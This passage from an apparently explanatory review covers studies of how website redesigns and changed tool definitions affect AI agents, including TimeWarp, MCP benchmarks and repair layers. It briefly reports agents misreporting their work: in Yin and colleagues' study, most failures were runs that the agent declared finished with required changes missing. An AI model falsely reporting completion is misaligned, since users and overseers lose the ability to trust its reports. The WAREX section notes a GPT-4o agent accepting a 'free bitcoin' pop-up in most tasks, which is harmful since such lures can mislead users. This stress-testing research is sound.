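| Test calls | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, APIs seen in training | 74–86 | 10–15 |
| Successful, new APIs | 35.6 | 13.4 |
| Failed, new APIs | 89.9 | 10.7 |

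The last row is a real improvement on a simulator that approves everything. The second row is less encouraging for dead services. If nobody recorded a service's responses before it closed, MirrorAPI has only the documentation to work from and imitates the service much less faithfully, so an API is best recorded while it still works.

Guo and colleagues also compared agents' scores with real and simulated APIs. They couldn't use the old test tasks because many of the APIs no longer existed, so they generated new tasks and kept the 158 whose APIs all worked. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while those with GPT-4o as the simulator were clearly lower. The comparison could not include the dead services that MirrorAPI is meant to replace.

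The benchmark uses a further version of MirrorAPI, trained on 110,700 stored calls. The paper describes these as real API data, although the earlier server also saved simulated responses. On this version, with GPT-4o as judge, ToolLLaMA without search scored 22.8%, compared with a corrected 48.2% on the old server. The two scores aren't directly comparable because both the simulator and the judge changed. MirrorAPI doesn't simulate outages or connection problems, which agents have to handle in real use.

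### Keeping benchmarks on real MCP servers working

Recent benchmarks often use real MCP servers instead of imitations. Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server configurations from a marketplace and removed those that needed an access key, then those of low quality. They packaged the remaining 70 servers, with 527 tools, in a Docker container, a sealed software environment that runs the same way on any computer. Their 95 everyday tasks cover topics such as news, share prices and spreadsheets.

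The container fixes the servers' code and tool definitions, so a new release can't rename a parameter during a test. Mo and colleagues argue that MCP is more stable than older APIs because developers distribute servers as packages. That is true of a saved copy, but not of MCP servers in general, whose tools change and whose remote endpoints often stop responding.

Even a saved server may fetch its data from a live website or API. If a news site changes its API, the server's developer may publish a fix, but the copy in the container won't receive it. Freezing the server keeps its own interface from changing, but can make the benchmark more vulnerable to changes in the services it calls. Leaving out servers that require API keys makes the set easier to run, but it also excludes many commercial services, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how agents cope with those.

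Content drift also remains, since answers such as share prices change from day to day. Mo and colleagues therefore give each task a list of key points that a successful run must meet, rather than a fixed answer. A language model checks the agent's actions and tool responses against this list. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the verdicts matched people's in about 80% of cases.

Another approach is to prefer questions whose answers are unlikely to change. *TOUCAN* (2025), a project that generates training data from real MCP servers, has a model rate each question on a five-step scale from "highly unstable" to "highly stable", according to how much the answer depends on real-time data, location or the system. Benchmark maintainers could use the same scale to decide which tasks to check most often. However, the scale rates only the stability of the answer. Even a question about a historical date becomes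 impossible if the only server that can answer it shuts down.

Maintainers can keep one working sequence of calls for every task and run it just before and after each test. If the sequence fails both times, they can look for the cause before blaming an agent. They can also save the responses to help build a simulator if the service later closes.

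## Testing a web agent on several versions of the same site

A version test of a web agent changes only the interface. The same agent attempts the same tasks on two or more versions of a site, with the same data behind each. If it usually finds a kettle's price on the old version of a shop's site and usually fails on the new one, the new interface is the cause.

Ishmam and Marino built TimeWarp, which appears to be the most extensive published test of this kind for websites.

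### Three sites with six interfaces each

TimeWarp consists of three sandbox replicas of websites. Wiki has articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, News has Wikinews articles in the style of the BBC's site, and Shop has about 1.18 million products that earlier researchers copied from Amazon. Each site has one store of data and six interchangeable front ends. The first five imitate successive periods of web design, which for Wiki are 2001, 2002, 2003–04, 2005–22 and 2023–25. The sixth is a minimal design that doesn't represent any period.

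Because saved pages can't run new searches, Ishmam and Marino rebuilt each interface as a working site modeled on Internet Archive copies. They also wrote the code in the style of each period, so the HTML and the accessibility tree change along with the appearance. The archive had no 2001 Wikipedia article pages, so they inferred the article design from the main page.

The versions differ in ways that affect what an agent has to do. In the oldest version of Wiki, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact matches, while later versions suggest articles as the user types. In the 2024 version of News, the agent has to click an icon before it can enter a search. The 2025 version of Shop shows pop-up advertisements. The average number of interactive elements on a Shop page ranges from 4 to 35, depending on the version. Wiki changes much less, and the length of its accessibility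 tree varies by only 13%.

The 231 goals include counting sound bars under $150, ordering a particular product and combining facts from several sites. Running each goal on six versions gives 1,386 tasks. Ishmam and Marino used 128 goals for training and kept 103 for testing.

For 229 of the goals, a program compares the agent's final message with the correct text, number or list. An agent that places an order must report a confirmation code, which the shop computes from the product and the chosen options. A language model judges the other two goals, which are subjective. The same checks work on every version of the site because they don't depend on the steps the agent takes or on the page's code.

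### Text and marked screenshots

Two of the models that Ishmam and Marino tested without extra training, Qwen-3 VL 8B and Gemma-3 12B, can read both text and images. The table gives their success rates in percent:

| Model and observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
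| Qwen, set-of-marks | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemma, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma, set-of-marks | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

Qwen's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% with set-of-marks but varied by only 7 to 8 points with text, so the larger spread comes from the type of observation. One cause was that several models, especially those using images, couldn't find the search box in the oldest Wiki and kept clicking on things that weren't clickable.

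The advantage of text is less general than Qwen's results suggest. Gemma's spread in percentage points was about the same with marks as with text. Qwen had most of its trouble with marks on the three oldest designs. Between versions 4 and 5, the step most like a recent redesign, Qwen's score fell by 7.2 points with marks and by 8.1 with the accessibility tree.

Some of the variation is also chance. Each version had 103 test goals and three runs, or 309 attempts. For a success rate of 23%, the standard error is at most

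√(0.23 × 0.77 / 309) ≈ 2.4 percentage points,

if the attempts are independent. Among six identical interfaces, errors of that size would typically produce a gap of about 6 points between the best and the worst. The text agents' spreads are only slightly larger than that, while Qwen's 18.8 points with marks are far beyond it.

Low scores make agents look steadier than they are. With plain screenshots, Qwen's score varied by one percentage point across the versions of the site, but it averaged only 0.6%.

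People completed 97.1% of the tasks on each version, so the old designs were usable. The rates are identical partly because of how the tasks were tested. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then retried the tasks they had failed, and some of the harder ones they had solved, on all six. An easy task therefore had to be completed only once, and participants had another chance at any task they failed.

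Ishmam and Marino also report a flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. They take a flip as a sign that the version caused the failure. The rate was 75.3% for the text-only model Qwen-3 4B. But an agent with a 20% chance of solving any goal would flip on about 74% of the goals (1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶) if it tried each one once on six identical interfaces. A weak agent's flip rate is therefore little evidence of the effect of redesigns without repeated runs on one version for comparison.

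### Training on one version or several

Training affected Qwen-3 4B more than the interface did. These are its success rates with the accessibility tree:

| Trained on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

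Training on version 1 raised the model's score on that version by one point but lowered its score on version 5 by nine. Training on version 5 lowered the score on version 1 by a similar amount. The model had apparently learned habits that suited the interface it was trained on but hurt its performance on others.

After training on five versions, the model scored 29.7% on the unseen sixth, up from 23.0% before training. This is encouraging, but the five versions supplied about five times as many examples as one version did, and a fair comparison with training on one version would use the same number. The untrained model also did best on the sixth version, so that version is a fairly easy test of how the model would handle a future redesign. Not every model improved. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a variant that reasons at length before acting, scored 29.5% on the sixth version without training and 27.9%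 after training on the other five.

Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical reason to prefer more versions. Suppose the training and future versions are random draws from the same distribution, and the developer trains on k versions with M examples from each. With high probability,

loss on a new version ≤ training loss + B√(c / 2kM) + B√(c / 2k).

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example, and c grows with the number of models that training could produce. More examples per version shrink the middle term, but only more versions shrink the last one. The formula shows why more versions help, but its guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice. For a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters, c is about 44 billion, so with five versions the last term is more than 60,000 times B, although the loss can never exceed B.

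### How TimeTraj reuses a plan

Training on six versions requires successful runs on all six, and a recording of clicks from one version is mostly useless on another. TimeTraj, Ishmam and Marino's method for collecting these runs, gets around this by having people check a plan instead of recording clicks:

1. Language models draft a plan from the goal and the correct answer.
2. A person tries the plan on one version, corrects it and adds checkpoints. The plan must not depend on that version's layout.
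3. GPT-5 follows the plan on every version and works out the actions needed on each.
4. An automatic judge checks the results, and the researchers keep the successful runs.

One task is to find out whether the Biology article, the Physics article or both mention biophysics as a related page or branch. The plan is to search for each article, check its related pages and branches, and compare. GPT-5 has to find the search box at the bottom of the page in the oldest Wiki and at the top in later versions, but the plan stays the same. The plan would need to change only if the site removed a function it relies on, such as the list of related pages.

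The method produced successful runs for 757 of the 768 training tasks. This doesn't show that GPT-5 handles redesigns well, because it received the correct answer along with the plan. In a small trial without human corrections, success fell to between 60% and 70%. In a check on 20 goals, a person took 27 seconds per goal to refine a plan, compared with almost two minutes to record the actions by hand.

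The usual way to train on such runs, called behaviour cloning, teaches the model to imitate only the actions. Ishmam and Marino also trained it on the reasoning, plans and notes that GPT-5 wrote at each step. This made a large difference for Qwen-3 4B, even with runs from all six versions in every case:

| Training for Qwen-3 4B | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| Actions only | 18.5% |
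| Actions and reasoning | 27.4% |
| Actions, reasoning, plans and notes | 37.7% |

Seeing more interfaces doesn't by itself explain the rise from 20.4% to 37.7%, because training on all six versions with actions alone left the model slightly worse than before. After the full training, the gap between the site versions where the model did best and worst grew from 4.5 to 5.8 points. The flip rate fell to 63.8%, which is better evidence of consistency, since an agent succeeding at random 37.7% of the time would flip on about 94% of goals. Among the other models, Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.7% to 27.0%, while Qwen-3 4B Thinking fell from 28.8% to 27.4%.

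Training an agent on each new version of a site to keep it current may worsen its performance on versions it has already learned. When Ishmam and Marino trained two models on version 6 and then on version 1, the second round lowered their scores on version 6. They suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The second round included no examples from version 6, which would have counteracted parameter changes that hurt performance on that version. Mixing old examples with new ones is a common remedy, but the experiment didn't test it. It also covered only one order, from the minimal sixth design to the oldest one.

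### What is known about stronger models

Ishmam and Marino tested only agents built on small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their highest average was 37.7%. A frontier model might handle all six versions easily, or it might solve more of the goals but still fail many of them after a redesign. The versions cover about 25 years of web design, while a working agent is more likely to face a smaller change, such as a new menu or checkout page.

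No published study appears to have tested a frontier model on successive redesigns of the same website. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a paper on agents for personalized mobile apps, likewise describes existing robustness studies as focused on synthetic or temporary changes.

The closest web experiment with larger models is by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*. They generated ten websites with 149 tasks and then distorted them. One distortion changed text sizes, rotated elements and moved them around. Another cluttered the page's code with hidden elements and broken-up text. In a third, some controls needed a double click instead of a single one, with no notice on the page. The agents received both screenshots and HTML, and their score is the share of checkpoints passed:

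| Model | Original site | Altered appearance | Cluttered code | Unannounced double click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 49.6% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 51.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 28.9% |

People passed every checkpoint in all four conditions. The models' scores fell far more when a familiar control worked differently than when it looked different. A notice explaining the double click raised their scores by only 6 to 11 points. Designers rarely rotate buttons or add unexplained double clicks, so these numbers don't predict the effect of a normal redesign. Newer models have also replaced all three models tested.

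In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 519 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same instruction, starting data and success criterion, but one of the two sites contains an obstacle, such as a hidden control, a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. The obstacles lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 72.1% to 44.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 54.5% to 31.6%. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell by 10 percentage points. Most of these obstacles are faults rather than new designs, but the paired method would work equally well for testing a redesign.

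Smaller changes can also affect agents' success. In *OpenApps* (2025), a set of six simple apps with adjustable appearance and content, the small model Kimi-VL-3B's average success rate ranged from 63% to 4% across app versions. *Affora* (2026) reports that agents' success on the same interaction tasks varied depending on whether the tasks were built with plain HTML or with one of eight libraries of ready-made page components. Switching libraries could therefore affect agents even if visitors saw little difference.

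A new interface can also help. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, ran 255 tasks on four real releases of each of six desktop applications. Their agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and controlled the applications through code instead of the screen. The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application. In QGIS, a mapping program, Haiku's success rose from 33% to 65%. (A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.)

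In one QGIS task, the agent had to make a map that groups countries' GDP into equal intervals. In the old release, it had to build eleven classes through a long chain of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation for this, and the agent finished in 11 turns. These agents started afresh on every release, so an agent that reuses steps saved from an old release might not benefit in the same way.

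### Data extraction from old and current pages

*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new versions of pages from real websites. In the task, a language model writes selectors that extract a particular value, such as a basketball player's height or a film's director, from similar pages. The old versions are saved copies from the early 2010s, and the new ones are from November 2025. The researchers kept only pages where the value was the same in both versions, which excludes content drift and left ten pages from each of ten sites.

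Yang and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) and recall (the share of correct values that the program finds). With GPT-4o, three methods that work from the HTML lost 15.1 points on average. Their own method, which first looks for the value in a screenshot, lost 8.2. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the losses were 17.5 and 8.6 points.

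Precision on the new pages stayed above 92%, so the programs mostly missed values instead of returning wrong ones. The visual method's advantage is less certain than the F1 scores suggest. With GPT-4o, its recall fell by 17 points, a larger drop than for two of the three HTML methods.

The models apparently wrote new selectors for each set of pages. If so, the experiment shows that current pages are harder to write selectors for, probably because their code is longer and more complex. It doesn't show how many selectors from the early 2010s would still work.

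### WAREX and its "site modifications"

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy between agents and websites to add network errors, server errors, slow scripts and pop-ups. They didn't test redesigns. Their abstract lists "general site modifications" among the hazards of the live web, but by this they mean modifications that cause unexpected pop-ups or broken functions.

The slow scripts come closest to an interface change, since they left some buttons missing or unresponsive. They hardly affected the WebVoyager agent on live websites, but they had more effect on agents using the replica sites in WebArena and another benchmark, REAL, because the replicas load fewer scripts and each delay disabled more of the page. The agents usually dealt with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. But when a pop-up offered free bitcoin, the GPT-4o agent clicked to accept in 109 of 112 tasks.

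Network errors reduced success on WebVoyager from 42% to 2%, and telling the agent to refresh the page after an error brought it back to 41%. On WebArena, the same instruction recovered less than half of the loss. Refreshing helps with temporary faults but not with design changes such as a removed button.

In the 2026 journal version, Kara and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of recovery from such failures and reported an 88.9% relative improvement in error recovery. The absolute gain could be small, since a rise from 9% to 17% would be an 88.9% relative improvement.

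### A small version test for your own agent

A team that runs a web agent can learn a lot by testing it on two versions of a site, with about 30 tasks and five runs of each task per version, or about 300 runs in total.

If the team owns the site, it can run the old and new releases side by side, each with a copy of the same database. The old version of someone else's site is usually unavailable, so the team can build a small replica or add its own front end to TimeWarp. A proxy like the one in WAREX can also change a live page before it reaches the agent, for example by replacing the word "Search" with an icon, but this tests only the changes the team has thought of.

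Most of the tasks should use the part of the site that changed, but a few should avoid it. If scores on the unaffected tasks also fall, something other than the redesign is probably responsible. A person should first complete every task on both versions to confirm that it is still possible. It also helps to choose tasks that the agent usually, but not always, completes on the old version, because its score can't drop on a task it always fails. The runs used to choose the tasks should not count in the results, since some of those successes were luck.

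Before each run, the team resets the data and starts a new session. It keeps the model, instructions and time limit the same and alternates between the two versions of the site, so that a slow server or an unannounced model update doesn't affect only one version. The step limit should be generous, because a new menu may add steps without making the task impossible. The extra steps and cost are worth recording separately.

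A test should check the final answer or the site's database rather than the agent's clicks or its own report. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for their six text-based agents, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

If the agent uses saved selectors, notes or example runs, the team should test it with and without them:

| | Without saved material | With material from the old version |
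|---|---|---|
| **Old interface** | Normal performance | Benefit of the saved material |
| **New interface** | Difficulty of the new pages | Harm from outdated material |

This doubles the number of runs, but it shows whether the new pages are harder in themselves or the agent is still acting as if it were on the old ones.

The effect of a redesign can be estimated by subtracting each task's success rate on the new version from its rate on the old one, then averaging the differences. If the average drop over 30 tasks is 12 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 / √30, or about 5.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 23 points. The redesign probably lowered the success rate, but 30 tasks are too few to estimate the drop precisely. Adding more tasks usually narrows the interval more than repeating the same ones.

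Counting only the tasks that an agent solved before and fails now would exaggerate the harm. Yin and colleagues' agents failed on 40% to 68% of the tasks they had solved without an obstacle, but they might also have failed some of those tasks on a second try without one. The average difference avoids this problem because it also counts tasks on which the agent improved.

If the score has dropped, the team can undo one change at a time and repeat the affected tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes OpenApps as varying appearance and content independently, and the same approach works for labels, layout and the order of steps. In the kettle shop, the team can first give the search icon a text label in the page's code. If the agent then finds the kettle again, the missing label was the problem. Adding the label also helps people who use screen readers.

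## Testing a tool-using agent on changed tool definitions

Tool definitions are easier to change in an experiment than websites, because a researcher can add a tool or reword a description without building a new front end. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. They found that extra tools cause trouble, but their results differ on how much harm a reworded description does.

### Five rounds of edits to 123 servers

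Liu and colleagues, who also measured how often MCP servers change, built their test from 123 servers with 1,272 tools. None of the servers needs an access key, so the test leaves out many company-run services, which usually change more often. A language model wrote tasks that use tools from several servers, and 201 passed the quality checks. On average, the agent sees about 26 tools per task and needs about four calls.

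Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the servers' developers. In each round it chose one of 11 kinds of edit for a server and rewrote the source code. Four kinds affect whole tools, four affect parameters and three affect only descriptions. The edited tools then had to pass a syntax check and a set of generated test cases.

Liu and colleagues intended the edits to be backward compatible, so that old calls would still work, but their instructions to the model allowed edits that could break those calls. One kind of edit could make an optional parameter required, and another could remove a required parameter as long as the model flagged the problem. Broken old calls matter little here, because the agents received the current definitions at every stage. The experiment therefore shows how well an agent plans with new definitions, but doesn't cover applications that still use outdated ones.

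The tool definitions also changed a lot. The instructions were to make the largest changes that fitted a server's purpose. An average task uses nearly four servers, so after five rounds it involves about 19 edits.

### Scores after three and five rounds

Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of edits and after five. DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, judged how well each run fulfilled the task on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results for six of the models:

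| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Change | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% | 5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% | 5.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% | 6.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% | 4.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% | 4.45 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% | 3.20 |

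The percentages describe a fall in a quality rating, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4 failed 13.7% more tasks. Each score is the average of five evaluations. Judging by the variances Liu and colleagues report, the standard error of each fall is about 0.2 points. The falls of about one point for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are clearly larger than that, but the fall of 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.6 is only about twice as large.

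Weak models hardly changed, probably because they did so badly on the original servers that they had little to lose.

The judge seems adequate for this purpose. Three human experts ranked runs from the three stages, and their rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 with the judge's, where 1 means identical order.

### How the stability score works

A model can score well on average and still be unreliable from one version to the next. To account for this, Liu and colleagues take the mean of a model's three scores on each task, subtract the standard deviation of those scores, and average the results over all tasks.

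Suppose a model scores 8, 7 and 5 on one task. The mean is 6.67. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4.67, and the formula divides them by 2, one less than the number of versions:

standard deviation = √(4.67 / 2) ≈ 1.53

stability score = 6.67 − 1.53 ≈ 5.14

A model that scores 6 on every version gets a stability score of 6, while a model that declines from 8 to 5 gets 5.14, even though the declining model did better on two of the three versions. The order of the scores doesn't affect the result, so a model that improves from 5 to 8 also gets 5.14.

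These properties affect the ranking. GPT-5.1 had a higher task score than Gemma 4 at all three stages, but Gemma 4 had a higher stability score, which Liu and colleagues present as Gemma overtaking GPT-5.1.

The stability score also falls when scores vary by chance. GPT-5.4's average over the three stages is 6.74 and its stability score is 5.20, so its scores on a typical task had a standard deviation of about 1.5. If every task had followed the average decline from 7.23 to 6.24, the standard deviation would have been about 0.5. Much of the variation must come from tasks whose scores rose or fell by different amounts, and some of it could be luck. Three runs on the unedited servers would have shown how much the scores vary by chance.

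### Which edits did the most harm

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of edit for GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models:

| Edit | Estimated effect on the task score |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and reword related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Reword a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function to another | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters | +0.08 |
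| Replace a tool | +0.10 |

The pattern makes sense because a new tool gives the agent another option to consider at each step, and removing a redundant tool simplifies the choice.

The exact numbers are less reliable. When a task involved several edits, Liu and colleagues divided the change in score equally among them. If a server gained a tool and lost a parameter, and the score fell by one point, each edit was assigned half a point of the loss, even if the new tool caused all of it. Claude also chose the edits to suit each server, so the servers that gained tools may differ from those that lost them.

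Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or stopping too early, rose by about 35% with the new tools. Reasoning errors, in which the agent misreads a tool's output, rose by about the same amount. The exact figures are 34.1% and 35.6%, but the paper's introduction and analysis differ on which figure belongs to which type of error. Invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly.

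### A train search that lost most of its trains

In one task, the agent has to plan a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai, check the morning's high-speed trains and add them to a file. The original `get-tickets` tool accepts either a name or a station code as the place of departure. With that definition, the agent passed the city names, got the trains between the two cities and earned a perfect score.

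An edit then added a remark to the parameter's description that another tool, `get-station-code-of-citys`, can look up the station code. The old call would still have worked, but the agent treated the remark as a required step. It looked up one code for each city and searched only between the stations VNP and SHH. It missed the trains that use the cities' other stations, and its score fell to 5.

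No call failed, and the shorter list looked like a normal answer. A clearer description would probably have prevented the mistake, for example one with a note that a station code limits the search to one station.

In a similar search for trains from Hangzhou to Beijing, the edited tool had two new price-filter parameters, `minPrice` and `maxPrice`. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, so the search found no trains. The agent repeated its mistake, and its score fell from 10 to 4.

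A third case is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to publish a web page listing the latest papers on a topic. After an edit to the description of its page-fetching tool, the agent added two invalid settings to the search address. The search failed, and the agent published a list of papers from 2023 instead. Liu and colleagues blame the new description, but it mentioned a "configurable request body", which has little to do with settings in a web address. With only one run before the edit and one after, the agent might have made the same mistake with the old wording.

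### Real old versions, tested backwards

To check the simulated edits against real ones, Liu and colleagues ran 86 of the tasks on 50 historical server versions that still worked:

| Model | Current versions | Historical versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.56 | 6.63 | −12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.33 | 6.47 | −11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.40 | 7.10 | −4.1% |

They conclude that real updates cause the same problems as simulated ones. But the test goes from newer versions to older ones, and the agents scored higher on the newer versions. If the table showed the effect of updating, it would show that updates improved the agents' scores.

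A more likely explanation is that the researchers wrote the tasks for the current servers. An older version may lack a tool or option that a task needs, in which case even a perfect agent would do worse with that version.

The same doubt applies to the main experiment, because its tasks also came from the original servers and scores fell as the servers diverged from that version. Poor fit between tasks and servers should explain less of the loss there, since the edits were supposed to preserve every function. To separate the two causes, researchers could write half the tasks for the old version and half for the new, and keep only those that a person can complete on both.

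Liu and colleagues also tested two additions to GPT-5.4 on the most heavily edited servers. A memory of past workflows raised its score from 6.24 to 6.71, and a step in which the model reflects on its mistakes raised it to 6.60. They didn't test either addition on the original servers, so it's unclear whether the additions help more with changed tools than with unchanged ones.

### Editing one definition at a time

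Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a smaller unit, the single tool call. They changed the tools' definitions but not what the tools do, and checked whether the model still produced the right call. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small and open. They used 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH, in which the details of a request are spread over a conversation, and 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

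On the DICE-BENCH dialogues, they also tested each kind of change separately:

| Change | Correct before | Correct after | Loss in points | Net calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples or marketing language in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Parameters renamed or reordered | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 | 2 |
| One distractor tool with an overlapping description | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 14 |
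| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 | 15 |

The "before" column shows four runs of the same unchanged test, and their results differ by up to one percentage point, or three calls. The losses from changes to descriptions and parameters are about that size, so they could be due to chance. The loss from the distractor is clearly larger.

Even so, this is a special case because each unmodified DICE-BENCH task shows the model only one tool. With the distractor added, the model had to choose between two. Going from 26 tools to 27 might do much less harm.

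### Checking a call and repairing it

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair layer called SchemaShield-Lite, which needs no extra training. It works in four steps:

1. It presents each tool as a short card with the current name, description, required fields and types.
2. After the model writes a call, a program checks the tool name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments against the current definition.
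3. If the model has left out the tool name, the system asks it to choose again from the available tools.
4. If the call is still invalid, the model gets one chance to repair it. It sees the request, the card, the invalid call and a list of the errors.

A call that still uses Stripe's old parameter name, `delay_days`, would fail this check if the new parameter is required. If the new parameter is optional, the program would also have to reject unknown fields to catch the call.

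With all the changes applied, the repair layer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. A separate set of runs compared it with simpler remedies:

| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| The same request again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| A notice that the call was invalid, with the tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

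Repeating the request is a weak comparison because the researchers had set the model to give its most likely answer each time, so it mostly repeated itself. The notice with the tool names is a fairer comparison, and the repair layer still beat it by 6 points on DICE-BENCH and 17 on BFCL. Telling the model exactly what is wrong with a call evidently helps.

Some of the improvement has nothing to do with changed definitions. The repair layer corrected 29 calls on DICE-BENCH, but the model had also got 10 of those wrong with the original definitions. The same was true of 12 of the 45 calls it corrected on BFCL. This explains how accuracy on DICE-BENCH could rise above the 76% that the model achieved before any change. Running the repair layer on the original definitions too would have shown how much of its benefit is specific to drift.

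Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no repair that broke a correct call. The design nearly guarantees this, because only invalid calls go to repair. For the same reason, the layer can't correct a valid call that contains a wrong value. On the full sets, 22 of the 85 wrong DICE-BENCH calls and 11 of the 84 wrong BFCL calls passed the check. The layer would have done little for the train search, where every call was valid.

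Repair also takes time and money. On DICE-BENCH, it ran on 16% of tasks and increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes and providers charge for, by 33%. On BFCL, it ran on 32% of tasks and increased the number of tokens by 47%. Each BFCL repair took 13 seconds on average, which added about 3.5 seconds per task when averaged over all tasks.

The benefit depends heavily on the model. On BFCL with changed definitions, three others had these results:

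| Model | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 86.0% |

Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool name. In 43 cases, the system still had no tool to check the call against, and it recovered only 1 of the 11 calls that the changes had broken. GPT-4o-mini's score fell only 2.5 points from the 86.5% it had on the original definitions, which left little to repair. Its two-point gain is only four calls and could be chance.

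### A repaired call may not finish the task

An agent can recover from an error and still fail to do what the user wanted. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) measures these two outcomes separately, using simulated tools that fail in planned ways, including changes to the schema that a tool expects. The agents tested were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models.

A basic agent completed 50.3% of the tasks with schema changes but never recovered from an error. With an added rule that repairs arguments, its recovery rate rose to 49.7%, but its completion rate fell slightly to 49.7%. It also broke the benchmark's policy rules more often on these tasks.

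These numbers are weak evidence about language models, which can interpret an error in ways that a fixed rule can't. But they do show that an agent can get more calls accepted or recover from more errors without completing more tasks, so a test should count completed tasks.

### Why the results on descriptions differ

Liu and colleagues list reworded tool descriptions among the most harmful edits, with an effect of 0.81 points on a ten-point scale. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that they made almost no difference, changing accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The two studies disagree, even allowing for the different units.

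The number of tools is probably the main reason. An agent uses descriptions to choose between tools and order its steps. Most DICE-BENCH dialogues test neither skill because they involve only one tool and one call. A model can ignore a line of marketing language and still fill in the right fields. In the train search, by contrast, the new wording led the agent to add a step, and every later step used the wrong stations.

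The edits also differed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added outdated examples and promotional wording, which a model may learn to disregard. Liu and colleagues used a model to make the description clearer and more accurate, so an agent had good reason to take it seriously.

Part of the disagreement could also come from how Liu and colleagues divided the losses. If a server received a new tool in one round and a new description in another, they attributed half of any loss to the description. Applying only description edits to their servers would test the 0.81 figure.

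Until someone runs that test, a developer whose agent uses many tools together should test any reworded tool descriptions. Rewording is a minor concern for an agent with a single tool.

### Models trained on a fixed set of tools

The agents discussed so far used general models with whatever tool definitions they were given. Some companies instead train a small model on their own tools, which raises the question of what happens when those tools change.

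Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12 simulated tools that look up places in Beijing, their phone numbers and their ticket prices. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded solutions. They trained another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself and earns a reward mainly for correct answers. Then they changed the tools. The rows that mention a price tool refer to the one for adult tickets:

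| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
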